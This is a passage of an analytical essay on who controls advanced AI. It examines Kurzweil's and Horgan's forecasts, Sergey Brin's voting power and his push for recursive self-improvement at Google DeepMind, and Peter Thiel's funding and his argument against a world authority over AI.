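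The rich still have an advantage, but it is now mainly in how much AI they can run. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running one at full strength takes far more hardware than a phone or an ordinary laptop has. The owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies at once. For tasks such as searching for weaknesses in software or writing to every voter in a state, the number of copies may matter more than a small difference in model quality.

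### Cheap access and control

None of these figures measure who controls AI. A billion people have access to Gemini but no say in what Google trains next, and even users of Kimi depend on its developer for the next version.

Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), for instance, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the source of some long-unexplained numbers in a US cryptography standard. The public must therefore lag the leading laboratories by more than three months, though outsiders cannot tell how much more.

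A company may have good reasons to hold a model back, including safety, but the practice shows a weakness in the comparison with phones. A phone maker earns money by selling phones to as many people as possible. The owner of a very capable AI might earn more by using it, for example to trade shares or design drugs, than by selling it, and would then have no reason to make the best version cheap.

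Kurzweil's picture of the Singularity makes a short lead look more dangerous. In the 2001 essay he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and thinking a thousand times faster, so that one year would be like a millennium. At that speed, a laboratory with a three-month lead would be 250 years ahead. He also wrote there that progress would "literally get out of our control", though he expected the resulting intelligence to remain part of human civilisation.

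Kurzweil compares forecasting technology to forecasting the behaviour of a gas. Physicists can predict a gas's temperature and pressure without knowing the path of any single molecule, and he says the overall power of computing is similarly predictable, although the success of a particular company is not. This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts, but it also means that his law could hold whether a thousand firms shared the best AI or one man owned it.

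Kurzweil says little that is definite about who should have the technology. In passages Honigmann quotes from the 2024 book, he attributes the "idea that wealthy elites would simply hoard this new abundance" to a misunderstanding, and says that we should work towards a world in which AI's powers "are equally distributed". The first statement is a prediction, and if falling prices will deliver equal distribution anyway, nobody needs to work towards it as a goal. Honigmann called Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics" and asked whether he had ever met any of the wealthy elite.

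Kurzweil does not expect governments to do much of that work. In 2005 he argued that regulation had had no measurable effect on the trends he described and that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them. He seems to place more trust in companies. PC Gamer quotes his claim that all the major ones put more effort into making their systems safe than into new advances. Rich Stanton, who wrote the article, did not believe this and thought nothing in tech had ever worked that way. Even if Kurzweil is right, the companies would be making that effort voluntarily, and the public would have no say if they stopped.

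### Horgan's doubts, before and after ChatGPT

John Horgan has argued with Kurzweil since 2008, when the two debated at the Singularity Summit in San Jose. Kurzweil showed charts of accelerating technologies. Horgan replied that science had made little or no progress on cancer, schizophrenia or the question of how brains make minds.

Two years later, in his post for Scientific American, Horgan criticized Kurzweil's claim that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that researchers in genetics and neuroscience kept finding deeper levels of complexity. He cited reports in the New York Times that medicine had gained little from the human genome in the ten years since its first draft, and that several promising cancer drugs had failed. He also thought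 a physicist who dated the peak of innovation to 1873 or 1916 was as "kooky" as Kurzweil.

Horgan's objection to Kurzweil's forecasts for AI has not held up well. In 2001 Kurzweil had called copying the design of the brain the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence, so Horgan had reason to think that the brain's mysteries would delay intelligent machines. But engineers instead trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without having to understand the brain first. Horgan may well have been right about the brain, but that turned out not to matter much for AI.

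In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that ChatGPT surprised him and says that the new AI systems are already transforming culture and will not go away. He still calls them "automated-plagiarism algorithms", but that description is no longer tenable, because AI has since helped to prove theorems that had no earlier proof to copy.

Horgan's doubts about medicine have held up better. According to the 2024 book, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, but cures have not become cheaper or more common at anything like that rate. Reading DNA is an information technology in Kurzweil's sense, but finding out what a drug does to a person over ten years still takes about ten years. Horgan goes too far when he says that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, because immunotherapy has given some patients with advanced disease years of extra life.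 His doubts are better supported for schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which nobody can yet cure.

Kurzweil's forecasts about death are bolder than his forecasts about AI, and much less evidence supports them. He expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medical progress will add at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his new book says the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. Even in the best decades of the past century, the longest-lived countries gained only about three months of life expectancy a year.

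The rate would have to roughly quadruple within a few years, and AI would have to produce most of that increase. This is conceivable if AI speeds up biology as much as it has sped up programming, but mortality trends show no sign of it yet. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, takes about 80 pills a day hoping to live until then, and plans to have his body frozen if he dies first.

Kurzweil also hopes to survive in digital form, and he has built a program that answers in the style of his late father, using everything his father wrote. Horgan's complaint that the mind-body problem remains unsolved applies here, because nobody knows how to tell whether such a copy would be conscious, let alone whether it would be the same person. Kurzweil more or less agrees. In 2005 he wrote that objective observation cannot settle whether a machine is conscious, and he predicted only that most people would come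 to believe that machines are conscious.

Horgan's 2025 essay focuses more on who wants the Singularity than on whether it will happen. In 2008 he had treated it as a harmless cult for techies. He writes that it now frightens him because some of the world's richest men have taken up versions of it and become close to President Donald Trump, who has encouraged investment in AI and cut its regulation. He blames AI for pollution, inequality, damage to democracy and a greater risk of world war, but mostly without supporting these claims, and he groups together men with quite different views of the future. Kurzweil's reply about prices does not address Horgan's concern about political influence, because a chatbot's owner can still influence politicians even if the chatbot is free to everyone.

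## Brin, founder votes and control of Google's AI

Sergey Brin and Larry Page left their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but kept their majority of the votes. Brin has since returned to the company to work on Gemini, and has pressed for AI that helps build its own successors. His voting power is public record, but his influence inside the company is much harder to establish because most reporting about it relies on anonymous sources.

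### One vote, ten votes and none

Alphabet's Class A shares, with one vote each, and its voteless Class C shares trade on the stock exchange. The ten-vote Class B shares do not, and Alphabet's directors and executives hold 92% of them. Alphabet gave the number of Class A and Class B shares on 6 April 2026 in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial-data company, adds the number of Class C shares. In millions, the figures are:

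| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Shares held by Page and Brin | Their votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823.7 | 1 | 5,823.7 | less than 0.1 | less than 0.1 |
| B | 835.8 | 10 | 8,357.8 | 748.0 | 7,479.9 |
| C | 5,456.3 | 0 | 0 | not in the proxy statement | 0 |
| All | 12,115.8 | | 14,181.5 | | 7,479.9 |

Page holds 389.1 million Class B shares and Brin holds 358.9 million. Together they have 7,479.9 million of 14,181.5 million votes, or 52.7%. Their Class B shares make up 11.2% of Alphabet's voting shares and 6.2% of all its shares.

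Brin and Page's financial stake is larger than 6.2%, because they also own Class C shares. Brin had about 360 million in February, according to Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), a disclosure of an insider's share dealings. That brings his stake to about 5.9% of the company, while he holds 25.3% of the votes. If Page also owns about as many Class C shares as Class B shares, the two men own roughly 12% of Alphabet.

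Class C shares, which carry no votes, protect the founders' majority. Alphabet pays its staff in these shares, so it can issue hundreds of millions without diluting anyone's votes, and the founders can sell theirs without losing votes. If every Class C share carried one vote, Page and Brin would have about 42% of the votes, again assuming that Page's holdings resemble Brin's.

Selling Class B shares would weaken the founders' control, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. Each share sold takes ten votes from the founders and nine from the total. The founders have 389 million votes more than half the total, so they could sell about 71 million Class B shares, or 9% of their holding, before losing the majority.

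If Page opposed him and every shareholder voted, Brin would need about 52% of the votes that belong to everybody else.

Together the two founders can elect or remove any of Alphabet's ten directors, and through the board they can replace the chief executive. Shareholders do not vote on what a laboratory trains or when it releases a model, so the founders' votes affect Gemini only through the people they can replace.

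### The 2004 letter and the evidence since

When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin told investors in a letter that they were creating a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". They feared that pressure for good quarterly results would kill projects that needed years to succeed. They openly acknowledged that new shareholders would share fully in Google's profits but have little influence over its strategy.

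Alphabet's board quoted the letter in 2026 when it opposed a proposal to give every share one vote. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services made the proposal. The board replied that the existing structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it take calculated risks, citing AI as an example.

Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025, and over five years its shares did much better than those of its peers. It also raised capital spending by 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion, which investors worried about the next quarter might have resisted. But Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have prospered with one vote per share, and Microsoft and Amazon have also spent enormous sums on AI. Stability also didn't help Google make the most of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT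 five years later while Google held back.

Other shareholders overwhelmingly want to end the structure. The equal-voting proposal won 31.1% of the vote in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it would have won 95.9% without the Class B shares. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board. Google has been public for twenty-two years, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, recommends phasing out such structures over seven years.

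The founders have also used their votes to protect their control. According to the investors behind the proposal, other shareholders opposed creating the Class C shares, but insiders approved it with their ten-vote shares. This is much better evidence of the founders using their voting power than anything in the public record about Gemini.

The founders' votes did not change the result of any AI proposal at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. A proposal to write oversight of AI into the audit committee's charter won 3.7% of the vote, and would have won about 11.5% without the Class B shares. The most popular AI proposal, for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI, won 12.2%, or an estimated 37.6% without the Class B shares. Excluding those shares would have changed only the results on equal voting and executive pay, and neither vote was binding on the board.

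Equal voting would give no more say to people who use Gemini but own no shares. It would shift power mainly to large fund managers such as BlackRock, the biggest outside shareholder listed in the proxy statement. Those managers might be more cautious than the founders, or they might want AI to earn money sooner.

### How DeepMind lost its independence

The votes of Google's founders would matter less to AI if DeepMind, the company's main laboratory, had kept some independence. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with Thiel among their early investors. Google bought it in 2014, when Page was chief executive. Press reports at the time said DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board ever blocked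 any use of the technology.

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to its unnamed sources, DeepMind's founders had suggested a structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

Such a structure would have put a second group of people, with their own legal powers, between Alphabet's controlling shareholders and its most advanced research. DeepMind's own managers or trustees would have made the decisions, and the public would still have had no vote.

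In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. The merger made commercial sense because the two groups had been using scarce chips and researchers on overlapping work. It also committed DeepMind to Gemini, a product that much of Google's business would soon depend on.

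Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. In 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, with the task of building Gemini into the company's products. Four unnamed sources told Cai that some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence over the following months while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction.

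Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced a formal reorganisation on 5 August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He did not receive the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis had also worked under Pichai, so the change is partly one of status. But Hassabis was a founder of the laboratory and a Nobel laureate, and would have been harder to overrule than a senior vice-president.

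According to two of Cai's sources, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff the next day that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate organisation. Cai describes the changes as a further loss of DeepMind's autonomy, which Google had been reducing since 2014. Google's leaders told staff that day-to-day work would stay the same. That may have been true for most researchers, because five sources said Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year.

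ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that stepping back from daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development. If he is right that AGI is close, whoever runs Gemini from day to day may have more effect on it than he will.

It is unclear whether Brin had much to do with the reorganisation. One of Cai's sources said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. But Pichai had promoted Kavukcuoglu the year before, and Google had commercial reasons to change something. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was behind schedule, and unnamed sources told Cai that it had trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding.

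### Brin's return

Brin had expected to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés. The pandemic closed the cafés, and he told Stanford students in December 2025 that he had been "spiraling". Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the few employees Google was letting back into its offices and began working on what became Gemini. By this account, his return began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though ChatGPT made it more urgent.

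Brin's best-documented intervention was a February 2025 memo to staff working on Gemini, reported by the New York Times. He wrote that the final race to AGI had begun and that Google had what it needed to win. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week ideal for productivity. He expected AGI to arrive when AI began improving itself, which made a model's ability to write code especially important. The memo did not change Google's attendance policy, which required three days a week.

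One anonymous source told Cai that Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, and urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Two people said that in recent months he had urged important AI staff to focus entirely on Gemini.

The most serious claim about Brin's power has the weakest sourcing. A single unnamed person told Cai that Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement and did not make him available for an interview. The source may well be right despite being anonymous, since knowledgeable people often risk their jobs by speaking publicly. But nobody outside Google can tell how many chips or researchers moved, or whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would have moved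 them without him.

Brin himself has said he is a rabble-rouser who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team. He holds no executive post, but he is still a director of Alphabet and an employee on a salary of $1 a year. He also sits on the board's Executive Committee with Page and Pichai. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* notes that this committee did not meet in 2025, so if he steered Gemini that year, he apparently did not do it through the committee.

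Brin's votes could strengthen his informal influence even if he never mentioned them, because a manager who receives a suggestion from him knows that he and Page can replace the board that appoints Pichai. But engineers might listen just as carefully to a co-founder of Google who had sold every share. Staff would behave much the same way in either case, so it is difficult to say how much of his influence comes from the votes.

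### What Brin says about AGI and safety

Brin is confident that AGI is coming but much less sure what will follow. In May 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him and Hassabis at Google's developer conference. Brin expected AGI before 2030. Hassabis expected it just after and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Brin agreed with Hassabis that progress requires both more computing power and better algorithms.

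A year later, Brin was more specific about the remaining obstacles. *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (Liang, 2026) reports on a public question-and-answer session in Silicon Valley where he also described an emerging debate about what AGI means. If the term includes understanding the physical world, a model that writes excellent code may still fall short of it. In *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, Montti (2026) reports that Brin admitted he had no idea what comes after AGI.

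This answer was honest and fits the definition of the Singularity as a change too strange to foresee. But Brin has been urging his colleagues to speed up, when most people who couldn't see what lay ahead would slow down. He could reply that Google's rivals will reach the Singularity anyway, as Vinge predicted.

Brin has occasionally spoken about safety in public. In a 2018 letter to shareholders, he acknowledged legitimate concerns about AI's effects on jobs, its fairness and its safety, in which he included fears of the science-fiction kind. After Gemini produced racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures, he said in March 2024 that Google had "definitely messed up", Fortune reported. In the 2025 memo he complained that Google's products had too many filters and said the company should trust its users. These statements are consistent, since filtering a chatbot's answers does little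 to keep a self-improving system under control. But they give outsiders little idea of what, if anything, would persuade him to delay a model.

### Is Google's AI already improving itself?

Brin made his clearest public statement on recursive self-improvement in October 2026, in a round-table discussion about the development of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. 凤凰网科技's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports him saying that AI development inside Google was accelerating and that researchers and models were now building the next version together. He cited Google's earlier Flash models as evidence. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026) adds that he said the company was starting to step onto the treadmill of recursive self-improvement.

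Vihan Jain, who leads the work on recursive self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that teams refining a trained model had begun to ask for a quota of Argon's time instead of chips. This suggests that AI labour has become scarce inside the laboratory, but it does not show how much faster the work gets done.

Measurements that Google DeepMind published the same month suggest a slower change. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

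Even if Brin is right that AI helps to build its successors, the whole process may not become much faster. If writing code takes 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before. If coding took no time, the figure would be 80%, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, as happened with Moore's law, the extra work could cancel out a saving of that size.

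Kavukcuoglu has since spoken more like Brin. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October explanation of Argon's score, unless much changed within a few weeks or he was counting help that the earlier analysis had treated as routine. The October figures deserve more weight because they are measurements and a company in a race has little reason to understate its progress. But the company does have some reason to reassure people about safety, so it is not a disinterested source.

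If Brin did move people and chips to Gemini, some of Argon's improvement might be his doing. That part would appear in the October analysis as computing power or organisational investment, not as self-improving AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "recursive self-improvement". For Brin, it has started because models help people make better models. Cai uses the phrase for technology that can improve without human intervention. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used a similarly demanding definition in August and concluded that the industry had not reached it, partly because people still chose the research goals. Google's safety report on Argon also says that a person must review each code change before an engineer submits it. The quality of that review matters a great deal, because someone who approves hundreds of machine-written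 changes a day may stop reading them closely.

Others at Google share Brin's bet on recursive self-improvement. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* puts Google's 2026 spending on AI data centres and equipment at about $200 billion. Sekhon conceded that current technology was far from full self-improvement and that AI revenue did not yet support the spending, but he thought it would be unwise to bet against it. Brin may have had little persuading to do, since managers like Sekhon were already convinced.

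### Who could stop Brin?

Brin does not control Google's AI by himself. He and Page together could replace the people who do, but there is no public evidence that they have ever threatened to. In practice, his freedom depends on Pichai, the board, the law, and Google's staff and competitors.

Pichai has the authority to set budgets, appoint the head of Google DeepMind and refuse Brin's requests. He announced the August reorganisation, and Kavukcuoglu reports to him. But his roughly 228,000 Class A shares carry far less than 1% of the votes, and he would lose his job if the founders turned the board against him. This arrangement can work well for years while everybody agrees, but it would be tested if Pichai wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and Brin wanted to release it. Nobody outside the company knows whether that has happened.

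Seven of the ten directors count as independent, and they meet regularly without the founders. In October 2025 the board also created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once that year. But the two founders hold a majority of the votes that elect all ten directors. Independence here means having no close ties to the company's management, which helps against careless or self-interested executives. It helps less against a controlling shareholder who can vote a director out with or without cause.

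The law restrains the founders more when they might profit personally than when they take risks with technology. Under Delaware law, directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, and courts closely examine deals between a company and its controllers. Alphabet's audit committee therefore reviewed the rent that LTA Research, an airship company owned by an entity affiliated with Brin, pays for hangar space at Moffett Airfield. The rent was about $8.4 million over fifteen months, and the committee judged the terms fair. But judges seldom overrule directors' honest business decisions, and a decision to train a more dangerous model would usually count as one. Other laws can still bind Google whatever its owners want. In 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Brin must obey the law as it stands, though he can try to change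 it and has put money into California politics.

Competitors limit what Brin can achieve. Gemini 3 briefly took the lead in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it, and Brin's urging had not restored the lead by August. As long as customers can go elsewhere, Google cannot dictate the terms on which the world uses AI. But competition also makes it harder for anyone at Google to argue for caution. Brin's appeals to staff in 2025 and 2026 were about catching up or winning, so competition has probably increased his influence within the company while weakening Google's own position.

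The staff may be the check that worries Google's leaders most, because frontier research depends on a small number of people who can easily find work elsewhere. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the reorganisation to start Discovery Loop with three other prominent Google researchers. Their company will try to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form much like Singularity University's, and Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely financial. The company still has ties to Google, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power.

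## Thiel's money and his argument against a world authority over AI

Peter Thiel was paying for work on superhuman AI by 2006, when few investors took the idea seriously. He has never run a frontier laboratory, and he had no say in what most of the groups he funded went on to do. Some of them feared AI and others were trying to build it. Thiel now argues in lectures that a world authority created to control AI would be more dangerous than AI itself. He has kept real power over Palantir, which sells governments the kind of software such an authority would need.

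### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He is now best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but he began by trying to build it. The institute's early projects included a programming language intended to help create superhuman AI and a text called "Creating Friendly AI", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After the 2012 Summit, the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

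Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute from 2004 to 2009, moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Singularity Summit and recruited Thiel as a donor. According to the *Thiel Foundation* page on Live Forever Club, a life-extension website, Thiel offered in February 2006 to match up to $100,000 in other people's donations, and in May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 match. He also joined the advisory board and took part in the first Summit, at Stanford in May 2006.

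The dates come from a fan site, which is a weak source, but the institute itself has published the total. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in gifts from the Thiel Foundation. Open Philanthropy has given nearly ten times as much. MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the past five years.

The early gifts probably mattered more than their share of the total suggests, because the institute had few other large donors. But neither the gifts nor his role as an adviser gave Thiel control over its conclusions. Yudkowsky eventually called for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres. Thiel has since described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and Fortune (2026) reports that he named the climate activist Greta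 Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

### A quarter of DeepMind

The Summit also brought Thiel to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, when his company was almost unknown. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and he used the lecture as an "alibi" to get a minute with Thiel. millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind says that Shane Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

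Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about how good chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to a proper meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times account retold by Business Insider.

A man who now wants to stop AI helped one of the leading laboratories find its first major investor. This was less strange than it sounds, because in 2010 few people believed that anyone could build AGI, and those who did tended to meet at the same conference, whether they were hopeful, frightened or both. Legg, for example, was building AI when he said in 2011 that he considered it the greatest risk of the century.

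Thiel seems to have liked DeepMind partly because other investors did not. Another review of Mallaby's book, the LessWrong post *Book review*, says he was comfortable investing in 2010 because the idea was so contrarian, but by late 2012 he refused to put in more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre to call AGI "too mainstream" in 2012. A taste for unpopular ideas would explain Thiel's funding of both Yudkowsky and Hassabis better than any settled opinion about whether AI was dangerous.

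Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund, held 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 27.4%, when Google bought the company in January 2014. The figures are from DeepMind's annual return, as reported in Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The headline is true of each cofounder individually but not of the three together, who held 30.7% (Hassabis had 3,435,605 shares, Mustafa Suleyman 867,672 and Legg 736,406). At the reported price of $600 million, the fund's shares were worth about $164 million.

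A stake of that size gave the fund influence but not control. Luke Nosek represented the fund on the board, where the founders always had a majority, according to a DeepMind spokesperson. Thiel had wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London. Thiel had no formal say in the company after it was sold.

### OpenAI and Palantir

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and named Thiel among backers who had together pledged $1 billion. Altman then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, where Thiel was a part-time partner. The announcement did not give individual pledges. OpenAI later put the donations it had received at roughly $130 million, so the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to what any backer paid. Donors to a non-profit get no shares or votes, and Thiel was not a party to the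 later disputes over who should run OpenAI.

Thiel co-founded Palantir in 2003, and the CIA's venture-capital arm was an early investor. Its software connects records across a customer's separate databases, so that an analyst can look at one person's phone calls, bank transfers and border crossings together. Palantir does not train frontier models, but helps customers apply other companies' models to their own data. Its systems now run inside the US defence and intelligence agencies (The Washington Stand, *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age*, 2026).

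When Palantir went public in 2020, it created a special class of shares for Thiel and his co-founders Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen. As long as the three together keep a minimum holding, these shares raise their combined votes to just under half of the total, even if they sell most of their ordinary shares. Thiel shares this power with the other two, and Palantir uses advanced AI but does not develop the most capable models. He still has far more power there than he ever had at MIRI, DeepMind or OpenAI.

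### Escaping politics

Thiel's argument about AI grew out of an older one about government. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the website Cato Unbound, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He had concluded that voters would never choose the free markets he wanted. He also thought that governments grew in response to each crisis, and that the slump of 1920–21 was the last American depression that had not led to massive intervention.

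In the same essay he listed giving women the vote among the changes that had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. After an outcry he added that he did not want to take the vote away from anyone but had "little hope that voting will make things better". So he was not proposing to abolish elections, but he plainly did not think a majority vote was a good reason to restrict a technology.

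Thiel proposed to escape from politics, and named three places where technology might make that possible: the internet, outer space and floating settlements at sea. He described a "deadly race between politics and technology" and thought a single person might decide it by building "the machinery of freedom". Unlike Kurzweil, he rejected the idea that technology has a momentum of its own. If the future depends on what a few builders choose to do, as Thiel believes, those builders bear more responsibility for it than they would if they were only following a trend they did not create, as in Kurzweil's account.

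Thiel advised founders to seek a monopoly. In *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, he argued that competition erodes a company's profits and forces it to think only about survival, while a firm that has made something unique can plan for decades and look after its staff. He excluded firms that bully rivals or rely on government favours, and his main example was Google. But Google was slow to use the transformer, which suggests that profits and patience are not always enough for a company to take advantage of a new technology.

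Thiel also believes that technology has mostly stood still since the 1970s, a view he discussed with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) summarises Thiel's view that only digital technologies such as AI and blockchain have made substantial progress, and that the rest have suffered because people grew anxious about growth, avoided risk and put up regulatory barriers.

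The slow progress in medicine that Horgan complained about is consistent with the idea that fear and regulation hold back technology. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because chipmaking has been one of the least restricted industries and keeping Moore's law going has still taken ever more research. Discoveries in some fields seem to get harder because people make the easy ones first.

### From fear to a world state

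Since 2023 Thiel has combined these ideas into an argument about the Antichrist, the tyrant who, in Christian tradition, rules the world before its end. He set out the main steps on camera for the Hoover Institution in October 2024. He then gave four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit, and lectured in Paris in January 2026, Rome in March and Nashville in September and October. The lectures were private, so reports of what he said depend largely on leaks. The libertarian magazine Reason acquired recordings of the San Francisco lectures, and its article *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes them as surprisingly libertarian.

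Without the theology, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy civilisation, and people are right to worry about them.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept a global authority that promises to keep them safe.
3. That authority would need total control, because one laboratory outside its reach could still cause the disaster.
4. Once it covered the whole world, it would have no rivals and nobody could escape from it, so it would be very hard to remove.
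5. A world authority is therefore a greater danger than the technologies it is supposed to restrain.

Thiel accepts the first premise. He said in the first part of the Hoover Institution interview that AI's apocalyptic potential should be taken seriously. He arrived at the second premise through two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist takes over the world, but neither author convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks the invention of the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. Since 1945, a would-be world ruler has been able to talk constantly about the end of the world and offer "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him telling Douthat that people's usual political answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance".

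Thiel relies for his third premise on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom argued that some future invention might let small groups cause mass destruction, and that extremely effective policing and global governance might then be necessary. Thiel told his Hoover interviewer, Peter Robinson, that for AI this would mean a government able to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". However, Bostrom did not say that such an invention was certain, and he discussed the danger of tyranny himself.

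Thiel supported the fourth premise with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He said a world state would have "no outside left" and compared it to East Germany with no escape. He also expected its taxes to be very high, since nobody could move to Texas to avoid them.

The last step of Thiel's argument is the weakest. He told Robinson that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody worries about the Antichrist. Neglect can be a good reason to spend more time on a problem, but it doesn't show that the Antichrist is a bigger problem than Armageddon.

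Comparing the two dangers requires estimating how likely and how bad each one is. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4% but had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would do more harm than good only if the tyranny were more than 60% as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny were 3%, the tyranny would have to be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Thiel offers no such figures, so he shows that a world authority carries a risk, which might be enormous, but not that the risk outweighs the benefit.

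Thiel also weakens the claim that the tyranny would be permanent. He told Robinson that in the biblical accounts the one-world state comes first and then fails, and he imagined a world government under which "somehow the AI still goes mad". In that case the tyranny would not last, but it would not prevent the catastrophe either, so there would be even less reason to accept it.

### Emergencies that did not end

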